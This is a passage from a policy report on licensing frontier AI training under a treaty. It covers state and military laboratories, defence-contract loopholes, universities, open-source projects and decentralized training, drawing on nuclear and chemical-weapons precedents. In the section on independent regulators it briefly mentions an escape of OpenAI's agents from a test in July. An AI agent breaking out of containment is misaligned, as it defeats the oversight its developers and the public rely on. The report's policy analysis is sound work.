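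Even a fair procedure would affect the market for struggling developers. An unlicensed buyer, like a start-up about to cross the licensing threshold, would face delays that licensed rivals would not, so the largest laboratories could buy failed competitors' assets more cheaply. A provisional licence could let a new owner keep the staff together and run the existing model, but not train a new one. Some buyers would still withdraw, and a few research teams would probably break up with no benefit to safety.

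## Bringing in state laboratories and military programmes

All the buyers in the Aster example were private companies. If Norway's defence ministry, rather than Cygnet, had bought the weights and hired the same 80 researchers, the government would be training the model, and a Norwegian regulator would have to decide whether to license its own government.

Most of a regulator's powers are weaker when the licensee is part of the state. A fine moves money from one public account to another. Revoking the licence would mean closing a programme that a minister considers essential, and the minister may control the regulator's budget. In 2018 a British court fined AWE, the company that makes the country's nuclear warheads, one million pounds over an electrical accident. A private consortium ran AWE at the time, but the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2021, so a similar fine today would come out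 of the defence budget.

Secrecy makes oversight even harder. Inspectors may lack the clearances to see a military model, and foreign officials who review the regulator's work will almost never get them.

State ownership alone does much less harm. The French state owns the power company EDF, but an independent regulator licenses its reactors. In October 2016, when the state held about 85% of the shares, the regulator ordered EDF to shut five reactors just before winter to check their steel. The regulator's commissioners serve fixed terms, and the government cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome decision.

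### Immunity from foreign courts

Suppose a foreign government's laboratory trained a model without a licence, and the model damaged a Canadian hospital's records. If the hospital sued in Canada, it would face sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state. Most countries now make an exception for commercial activity. American judges consider the kind of act rather than the state's reason for it, so they might treat training as commercial because companies do it too. A 2004 UN convention lets judges consider the purpose in some cases, which could protect the state from a suit over the same training run if its army had ordered it. Even if the hospital won, it normally could not seize the state's military computers or embassy bank accounts to collect damages.

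State-owned companies get less protection. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that a company counts as part of a foreign state only if the state itself owns most of the shares, so a laboratory that a government owns through a holding company usually does not qualify. American prosecutors have charged Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, with helping Iran evade sanctions, and an appeals court refused it immunity in 2024.

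A treaty can remove much of the problem of state immunity in advance. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability bars states from claiming immunity when victims sue under it, except when a court tries to seize their property. Immunity also does little to stop a host state from preventing harm. If the ban on serving unlicensed customers also covered governments, Norway could stop a foreign ministry from using chips in Norway without suing anyone.

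### Civil and military lines in existing law

Existing regimes exclude military work in different ways, and few exclude a body simply because the state owns it. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant". This wording excludes submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for weapons, but includes the plants of state-owned EDF. The convention also lets members withhold national security information from their reports.

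A companion treaty from 1997, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, excludes military programmes unless a state chooses to declare their material. The treaty also applies once a state permanently transfers military waste to a civilian programme. An AI agreement could use the same rule for a model that begins in a defence ministry and later reaches civilian customers.

In the United States, Congress divided the old Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. One of its successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses civil reactors, while the Energy Department's laboratories largely authorize their own. The statute reproduced in Justia's *Exclusions from license requirement* (2018) exempts facilities built or run "under contract with and for the account of" the government from licensing, so the exclusion covers contractors as well as officials.

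The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, excludes state aircraft, meaning those used in military, customs and police services, regardless of who owns them. Emirates, for example, belongs to the government of Dubai but needs an operator certificate like any private airline. A test based on use would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer can serve a hospital and an army with the same model weights at the same time.

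The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the maker is a ministry or a company. It still covers systems sold for both military and civilian use. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a health ministry that put its own model on the market would have the same duties as a company.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes no exception for armies, which were the main reason for it. Each member must declare relevant sites, private or military, and admit inspectors from an international organization. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, for example, makes small quantities of nerve agent to test protective equipment, declares this work and receives inspectors.

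### State laboratories in the United States, China and the UAE

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. A company formed by the University of California, Texas A&M and the research institute Battelle runs Los Alamos, for example. A treaty that copied nuclear law would make the contractor the licence holder. But the department owns the computers and decides what they are used for, so it better fits a definition of the developer as whoever directs and pays for a training run.

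The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office in the department. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing.

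Most of the publicly described work applies existing models to scientific problems. For example, MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes how researchers at the laboratory connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes improvements to code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Few such projects would come near a threshold for training frontier models.

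State laboratories may soon have enough chips to cross a compute threshold. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. At about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% of top speed, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Officials could not easily separate the civil and military work of the department's Genesis Mission, because *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announces a single set of awards covering energy, basic science and national security.

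China's state-backed laboratories publish much of their work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, in 2021. The United States put the academy on its Entity List in March 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, makes the open Intern models. In 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. Through 2025, both laboratories trailed private developers such as DeepSeek. Their influence comes partly through people such as Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project and also co-founded Zhipu.

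The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and makes the Falcon models. The largest one it released in 2023 has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the same rule of thumb that gave 6 × 10^24 for Apertus, the Swiss universities' model. The institute would need a licence only under a low threshold, but the UAE has the money to exceed a high one quickly.

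### Commercial models under defence contracts

The American military buys most of its frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI worth up to $200 million each (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The military runs commercial models, some adapted for its users, on both classified and unclassified systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

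Licensing commercial developers would cover the main training runs behind most of the AI the military now uses. A military exemption would need to cover only later adaptation and use. Governments could probably accept this arrangement more easily than inspections of their classified networks, and it would leave little frontier training outside the regime.

But the government that issued the licence would also be a demanding customer. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it allow "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

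The Pentagon also wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If a licence required a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, a contract could ask the developer to remove a safeguard that the regulator had approved. Some military users have a good reason to want this, since they need to ask about such weapons to defend against them. OpenAI's published principles bar the military from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits cover how the military uses a model but give a regulator no information about how OpenAI trains one.

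### Three ways to write the treaty

Drafters could exempt state bodies, put them under an independent regulator, or make the state itself declare its work and accept inspections.

| Design | State institute that publishes its models | Private developer with a defence contract | Secret training run by a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | No licence | Licensed, unless contract work counts as state work | No duties |
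| Independent regulator | Licensed like a company | Licensed | Licensed only if the regulator has cleared staff and knows of the run |
| Declarations and inspections | State declares large runs and answers for them | Licensed, and the state declares the contract | State must declare the run but could hide it |

An exemption is the easiest option to negotiate and has the most precedents, but it would treat similar developers differently in countries whose leading laboratories are public. Abu Dhabi's institute could train any model without a licence, while a private start-up with the same budget would need one. A government could also buy a struggling developer to free it from supervision.

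### Private reactors under a government exemption

Nuclear law shows how a private developer can use an exemption meant for the state. In June 2025 the US Energy Department opened a pilot programme for companies to build test reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It relied on an old exclusion for facilities built under contract "for the account of" the government, which it had generally used at its own laboratories. Patel (2025), in *DOE Pilot Program Targets Three Nuclear Test Reactors for 2026 Criticality*, reports that the pilot extended this exclusion to private sites and that the companies pay for design, construction, operation and dismantling. Patel calls the legal basis a gray area. It is hard to see how a reactor built and run entirely at a company's expense is for the government's account.

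The department chose ten companies. By 1 July 2026, three of them, Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy, had started a self-sustaining chain reaction, Valar outside a national laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). The call for applications had appealed to developers by promising to "unlock the next level of private funding" and provide a fast track to a later NRC licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs*.

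The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) maintains that the department's review is fundamentally similar to the NRC's on safeguards and security. The department cut more than 900 pages from over 1,500 pages of guidance and removed six of the 17 steps before construction, all of which it regards as unnecessary. At least one of the three reactors, Antares's, ran at practically zero power and needed no cooling system, so the programme is not evidence that the shortcut is dangerous. But it does show that a department that promotes a technology can stretch a contract exemption to cover work that private investors fund and intend to sell.

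California's AI law *SB 53* (2025) already contains a similar gap. It excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal an incident involving a classified model, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California. The word "strictly" narrows the exception, but no court has interpreted it.

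### Aster Labs finds a government client

Suppose Canada has ordered Aster Labs to admit inspectors before its next training run, which will cost 300 million dollars, but the treaty exempts work under a defence contract. Aster Labs signs a five-million-dollar contract with a ministry and describes the run as national security research. The ministry gets the right to use the model, and Aster keeps the weights and sells a commercial version six months later. Genesis Mission teams have similar terms. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, they typically keep their inventions while the government gets rights to use them. Those terms are reasonable for research funding, but if such a contract also exempted a developer from licensing, five million dollars of public money would exempt a run that cost sixty times as much.

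The ministry might be quite willing. It would get a cheap model, and both sides could sincerely believe that the work served national security.

The strongest sign that a developer has moved a training run into a military programme to avoid licensing is a contract worth far less than the run costs. The $200 million ceiling in the Pentagon's 2025 contracts is about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so contracts of that size do not pay for a company's frontier research. A regulator should also be suspicious if the developer keeps the weights, if the contract follows soon after a new licence condition, or if the same team continues with the same code and chips under a new project name. After the move, the developer's chip use and electricity bills would no longer match the runs in its licence file, and it might release a commercial model for which the regulator had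 no record of a training run.

Some of these signs would be hard to see from outside. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with the four AI companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Genuine defence work also drops out of public view, so a missing record does not prove evasion. The regulator would need staff with security clearances who could read the contracts.

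A tighter exemption would remove most of the temptation. It could be limited to cases where the state paid for the whole training run, held the only copy of the weights and used the model solely for defence. The licence requirement would return as soon as anyone put the weights, or a model trained on the original model's outputs, to civilian use. Aster Labs would meet none of the three conditions.

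### An independent regulator for state bodies

Licensing a state laboratory works reasonably well if another, legally independent part of the state issues the licence. France does this with EDF, its state-owned power company, and China's nuclear regulator, part of the environment ministry, licenses plants run by state-owned companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Abu Dhabi's institute could hold developer licences on the same terms as private firms. Fines mean little to them, so the regulator would rely on orders to stop a training run, and the treaty could make the laboratory's director personally responsible for obeying.

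Some regulators would be much more independent than others. Where one ruling party directs both the laboratory and the regulator, foreign governments would have little reason to trust licensing decisions they could not check.

Britain has extended the arrangement to weapons work. Its civil nuclear regulator licenses the AWE sites and prosecuted the company over the 2017 accident that led to the fine, but it does not regulate warhead design. An AI regulator could likewise check how a military laboratory protects its model weights and contains its agents without examining what the agents are for. Such checks would be useful in a case like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, because a military agent that breaks out of a test is dangerous to outsiders whatever its mission.

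American weapons sites have a weaker system. Since 1988 a separate federal board has reviewed their safety, but it can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. No country now requires even this much for military AI.

### Declarations and inspections

A treaty can also place the duty directly on the state, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Each member would promise that no ministry, state laboratory or contractor under its direction would start a training run above the threshold without declaring it to an international body. If a member broke the promise, the others could complain or take it to an international tribunal whose jurisdiction it had accepted. Sovereign immunity would not be a defence there, because it protects states only from each other's national courts.

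The declarations could stay fairly general, covering the location of large computing sites, the number of chips, the size of each run and any serious escape or theft. Inspectors could check the declarations against the chips and electricity supply without seeing the model weights. Armies would still object, because the number of chips reveals something about their strength.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request an inspection at short notice, and the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment while it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. No member is publicly known to have used this power. The American law that implements the treaty also lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, so the treaty's strongest provision may be unusable against the United States.

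Inspections matter because governments have cheated without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound the Soviet Union directly but had no inspections. The Soviet government then built a large weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organization of tens of thousands of people whose official purpose was making medicines and vaccines. Inspections can still miss violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

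A data centre that trains weapons models looks like any other, which would make an AI programme easier to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. However, chip suppliers know how many chips they have delivered to each country, which would make hiding it harder. The United States and China are unlikely to accept inspectors in military data centres at first, but they might agree to declare each year how many chips their governments hold. Other members could compare these declarations with the suppliers' records.

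## Covering universities, open-source groups and decentralized training

Some groups that train language models have no person or company that other governments can hold responsible, whereas a secret military training run at least has a defence minister. A university team may borrow time on a public supercomputer, an open-source project may run on donated chips, and a decentralized run may combine machines owned by hundreds of strangers.

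### What universities can train

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024, finished the main training of a model with 535 billion weights on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights (here 23 billion) for each token, and it was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, the run took 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly 20 times as much as either of the project's two earlier mixture-of-experts models took. The Swiss universities' Apertus took more than twice as much as the new model.

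Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost nine years.

Public supercomputers are much larger. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips that can each do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of top speed the whole machine would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. But many projects share it, so no university team is likely to get all of it for that long. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in the EU, which engineers had previously thought infeasible. California is also planning a public cluster. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 created a consortium to design it, with a proposal due by 1 January 2027.

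A licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not affect any known university project today. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which Trager and colleagues gave as an example, would cover both Marin and Apertus.

### Exemptions for academic research

New York's RAISE Act will not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Legislature's *Section 1426* (2026). A university that sold access to a model would presumably lose the exemption for that work. The section also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutes, without limiting the exemption to academic research.

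California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Stanford's revenue would exceed the law's threshold, and ETH Zurich's might, so a single training run above 10^26 FLOP would give Stanford the same duties as OpenAI.

Public universities might not be covered by New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* even without the exemption. Like the Illinois law, the act appears to cover only people and private bodies, though these include any "group of persons acting in concert".

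New York's exemption depends on who employs the researchers, which can change while the research stays the same. All of Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit company. If the project had started at Columbia University and made the same move, it would have lost its exemption. A company could also benefit from the exemption by paying a university to train a model the company had designed, much as Aster Labs used a ministry's contract in the earlier example. The exemption would cover the university's part of the work, so the treaty would have to treat the sponsor as the developer.

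### The lighter licence for university reactors

Nuclear law requires universities to have licenses for their reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates about 30 research reactors, most of them on campuses. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate them only as much as it must to protect the public and national security, so that varied research can go on. At Reed College in Oregon, undergraduates who pass the NRC's examination operate a 250-kilowatt reactor. A typical power reactor produces about 12,000 times as much heat.

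A university that runs a research reactor still has to submit a safety analysis, employ licensed operators, and keep plans for security and emergencies. Once licensed, it is regulated more lightly than a power plant. NRC inspectors visit once a year, or every two years if the reactor is below two megawatts, whereas power plants have resident inspectors. Non-profit universities pay no annual fee. They also don't need the insurance that power companies must buy, because the government covers claims between 250,000 dollars and 500 million dollars. However, an operator needs a commercial licence if it spends more than 75% of its yearly reactor costs on selling services or energy.

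Smaller reactors still have accidents. In February 2021, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland failed to latch a fuel element properly, and it overheated and partly melted. The reactor stayed shut for about two years. Very little radiation reached the public, mainly because a 20-megawatt reactor holds much less dangerous material than a power plant.

A research licence could require a university or non-profit that trained a model above a threshold lower than the frontier one, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, to register each run, name a responsible officer, protect its unpublished weights and report incidents. The institution would need a full licence if it trained above the frontier threshold or sold more than a set share of its output. New York plans to divide the cost of its AI office among the large developers, but a research licensee should pay nothing, since a ten-person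 team could not afford a share.

The comparison is weaker on danger, because a reactor's power is a good guide to the harm it could do, while training compute is a rough guide at best. A university team that refined someone else's frontier model for research would use little compute but could still have a dangerous system. The conditions should therefore also apply to any unpublished frontier weights that a university holds, whoever trained them.

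### Who would hold an open-source project's licence

Several organizations support Marin. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), David Hall and Percy Liang created the project at Stanford, and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the chips. The chips are at CoreWeave, a cloud company. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) counts ten full-time staff.

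The earlier definition of a developer, as the organization that directs and pays for a run, does not identify the developer here, because one organization directs the run and another pays for it. Licensing the donor would be a mistake, because the Huang foundation cannot supervise the training, and few donors would give chips to researchers if that made them responsible for the results.

Licensing the lead maintainer fails because that person may be absent when a run starts. Hall was on holiday for part of the preparation and then ill with chikungunya for weeks, and his colleagues launched the run without him. Projects also change maintainers more often than they change employers.

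The host of the finished weights, usually Hugging Face, gets involved too late to influence training. It could still refuse to publish a model that lacks a licence number, which would be a useful extra check.

That leaves Open Athena, which employs the staff and can obey an order to stop. It has no shareholders, so it would have no one to name under New York's requirement to list everyone who owns 5% or more of a private developer. The regulator should ask for the names of its board members and major donors instead.

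Some groups have no organization like Open Athena behind them. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a chat group, trained a model with 20 billion weights in 2022 on chips from CoreWeave, and became a non-profit organization only in 2023. Under New York's phrase about people "acting in concert", an official could name such a group but might still not know whom to contact. A simpler solution is to require any group planning a covered training run to appoint one legal entity before a data centre may serve it.

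Licence conditions would be a bigger problem for these projects than the choice of licensee. Marin publishes its code, data and saved copies of the model, and anyone could follow the run live. Those records would give an inspector more information than most companies would willingly hand over. But a duty to keep weights secret, which makes sense for OpenAI, would end Marin as an open project. To license such a project, the regulator would have to decide before training whether the model would be safe to publish.

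For now that decision should be easy. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Marin's previous model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size, so publishing it gives malicious users very little they could not already get.

### Groups that adapt released models

Most open-source groups refine weights that a company has published, adapting them for a language, a profession or a hobby, rather than training a large model from scratch. New York's law leaves these groups out through its definition of a developer. The law counts the original training compute towards a model's total, so a refined copy of a very large model could still be a "frontier model". But a "frontier developer" is a person who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a hobbyist who adds a week of computing does not qualify.

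The EU's rule also excludes almost everyone, because a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three-quarters of the compute used in Marin's whole training run.

A licensing treaty should probably follow these laws and count only the compute that a group adds to an existing model. This is risky because refinement can strip a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. But thousands of people can do this at home, and no regulator could license them all. Regulators would do better to act before the original developer publishes the weights.

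### Training one model over the internet

Decentralized training is not run by a single company or in a single data centre. In ordinary training, chips exchange their corrections to the model after every step, over cables far faster than a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange for a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed. A run with 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

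Researchers get around this by exchanging less, and less often. Covenant-72B, a model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained with volunteers' servers, worked in rounds:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the data.
2. It trains that copy alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It calculates how its weights have changed and compresses the result. From every block of 4,096 changes it sends only the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed value, so the message shrinks by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146. The participant saves what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes.
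4. Everyone downloads the selected changes, averages them and applies the average, so that all copies match again.

The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the servers spent almost 95% of their time training.

The method reduces quality somewhat because the participants' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the training compute, a factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the same pattern would give a factor of 1.5^4.4 for 10,000 participants. They would need about six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond eight participants.

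Another method splits the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model Pluralis-8B into seven stages, and each participating machine held only one. This lets people join with ordinary gaming cards, which are too small to hold a whole large model. The paper maintains that no single party has the full weights. However, Pluralis, the company behind the run, hosted the service that saved copies of the run's progress, so it could presumably have assembled the full weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to make the weights impossible to collect from the participants. If it works, a regulator that ordered a developer to hand over or delete such a model might find nobody able to comply.

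Refining a model after its initial training is easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, refined an existing model of 32 billion weights this way to make INTELLECT-2, using more than 800 machines.

Large companies may also split a run among their own sites when they cannot find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) rightly separates this kind of run from community training. A developer licence easily covers the company's version because one organization owns or rents all the sites.

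### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues compare their run with two earlier ones whose organizers had to approve each participant. The table's FLOP figures use the six-operations rule, except Grok 4's, which is a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites at once, approved | 6 × 10^22 |
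| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 per round, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Marin 535B, in one data centre | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | One organization | 2.5 × 10^24 |
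| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | Not published | One company | 5 × 10^26 |

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. That is a respectable result for volunteers, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. After refinement, Covenant-72B scored 64% on school mathematics, against 79% for a similar model trained in a conventional data centre.

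The word "volunteers" is also slightly misleading for Covenant's participants. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips (a server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars), and the network paid them for useful work. At most 20 contributed to any round. Pluralis-8B is much closer to the popular idea of home computers training a model together, and it is by far the smallest run in the table.

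Companies in this field make larger claims. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model of 107 billion weights in July 2025, eight months before the publicity for Covenant-72B. Its press release does not give the number of training tokens, so the compute is unknown, and it describes a paper as peer-reviewed although the site hosting it does not review papers. The company has since restarted the training in public. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reported that another group trained an 8-billion-weight model on gaming cards for 6,500 dollars. At an assumed rent of 40 cents per card per hour, that would buy about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train the model on some 50 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used for Pluralis-8B.

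### How far it could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because it expects decentralized groups to struggle to gather enough chips, though it considers much larger runs technically feasible.

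Epoch AI compares decentralized training with two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A network that size would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about 30 billion dollars, which would pay for a data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralized training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their current growth rate could last three to six more years.

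Comparing decentralized training to Bitcoin mining seems to overstate how much computing power a decentralized project could attract. Bitcoin miners earn a predictable reward from machines that have no other use, while the owner of AI chips can rent them to a company for cash. A decentralized project would have to outbid that company or rely on chips that nobody else wants to rent.

Growth in the size of decentralized training runs may already have slowed. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, falls within that range. If growth had continued at 20 times a year, the largest run would now be close to 10^25 FLOP. No published run is near that size, though one could be under way.

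### License the coordinator

Every run in the table had a gatekeeper. Covenant-72B used a validator program that scored each participant's contribution and chose which ones to merge. Pluralis-8B had a single "Authorizer" that admitted machines, checked their software and assigned them to a stage. Companies with offices and employees are behind these programs. Covenant's participants also exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large American firm that would obey a court order. A licensing state could regulate all of these runs today by treating the company that organizes each one as its developer.

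This becomes harder if nobody in particular runs the gatekeeper. Financial regulators have already faced this problem. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, an online trading venture whose token holders made decisions by vote. The court let the agency serve the lawsuit through the group's help chat and online forum. In 2023 the court fined the group about $640,000 and ordered its website shut. The group never defended itself in court, so the case is little guide to what a more determined group could do. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because they were programs that nobody owned or could change.

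A training run is easier to stop than a finished program of that kind because it lasts for weeks, needs constant repairs, and depends on people to choose the data and fix errors. Those people direct the run even if they avoid forming a legal entity, and the treaty could make them jointly responsible if they fail to name a licensee.

### License the contributors

The treaty could also require a licence from anyone who supplies more than a certain share of a training run. This is workable with 20 participants, who each supply about 5%, but not at frontier scale. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 1,450 servers with eight B200 chips each, at 40% of top speed and ignoring the loss of quality. Each server would supply less than 0.1% of the total. Its top speed is 2 × 10^16 operations a second, a fifth of the level at which ControlAI would require a compute licence. With gaming cards,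 the run would need nearly 300,000 contributors.

Regulators would also struggle to find the participants in decentralized training. Lidin and colleagues can say only that "at least" 70 took part, because they counted account numbers on a blockchain, and accounts can change hands.

### A general licence for contributors

A general licence gives permission to everyone who meets its conditions, without an application. American nuclear law uses one for exit signs lit by tritium, a radioactive gas. A shop can put up one of these signs without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but must report a lost or broken sign and may not throw it in the rubbish.

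For decentralized training, the conditions could require contributors to check the coordinator's licence number, keep basic records and disconnect when a regulator orders it. Universities, cloud companies and small data centres would mostly comply, because they have reputations and contracts to protect. An anonymous owner of a gaming card might ignore the rule, but one card contributes almost nothing. The rule's main value would be making it unlawful for serious contributors to join a run without a licensed coordinator.

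### Leave the rest to chip controls

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that governments can regulate through large data centres. Chip controls would still help against a network like Covenant's, since suppliers know who buys B200 servers, but they would help much less against networks of gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone. The claim in the title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is sensible, because frontier companies can build more efficient data centres and have little reason to train this way.

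The best approach is probably to license coordinators, put contributors under a general licence, and accept that very small or fully anonymous training runs will escape licensing. Trying to license every owner of a suitable chip would lose much public goodwill and catch almost nobody dangerous.

### When the gap begins to matter

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a rough benchmark, appears to have matched GPT-5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times the compute of Covenant-72B. At the growth rate given by Epoch AI, decentralized runs would reach that scale in about ten months. They would also need data and skill comparable to Moonshot's, and Covenant-72B's results suggest that this is a larger obstacle than compute. A reasonable treaty would require monitoring of coordinators from about 10^24 FLOP and a licence from somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, well below the 10^26 that American state laws use.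 The threshold could be higher for a company training in its own data centre, because a regulator can more easily stop it later.

Even a run of that size would add little danger while anyone can download a better model. Someone who wants a capable model without safeguards would do far better to refine Kimi K3 than to organize a thousand strangers to train a new one. But if the treaty worked and the leading companies stopped publishing their strongest weights, decentralized training would become the main way to get an unlicensed model near the frontier, and people who now download models would have a reason to contribute their chips.

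## Setting licence conditions and grounds for revocation

Any licence holder, whether Aster Labs, a state institute or the coordinator of a scattered training run, would have to meet conditions for as long as it kept its licence. The regulator would also need ways to respond to a broken condition without revoking the licence. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That standard rules out many vague conditions, such as a requirement to develop AI responsibly, because an inspector could not tell whether Aster Labs had met them. An inspector could, however, check whether the company had logged every copy of its weights.

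| Condition | What Aster Labs would have to do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Win approval of a written safety argument before each large training run | British offshore oil rules |
| Security | Protect unpublished weights and training secrets, and log every copy | SB 53, nuclear material accounting |
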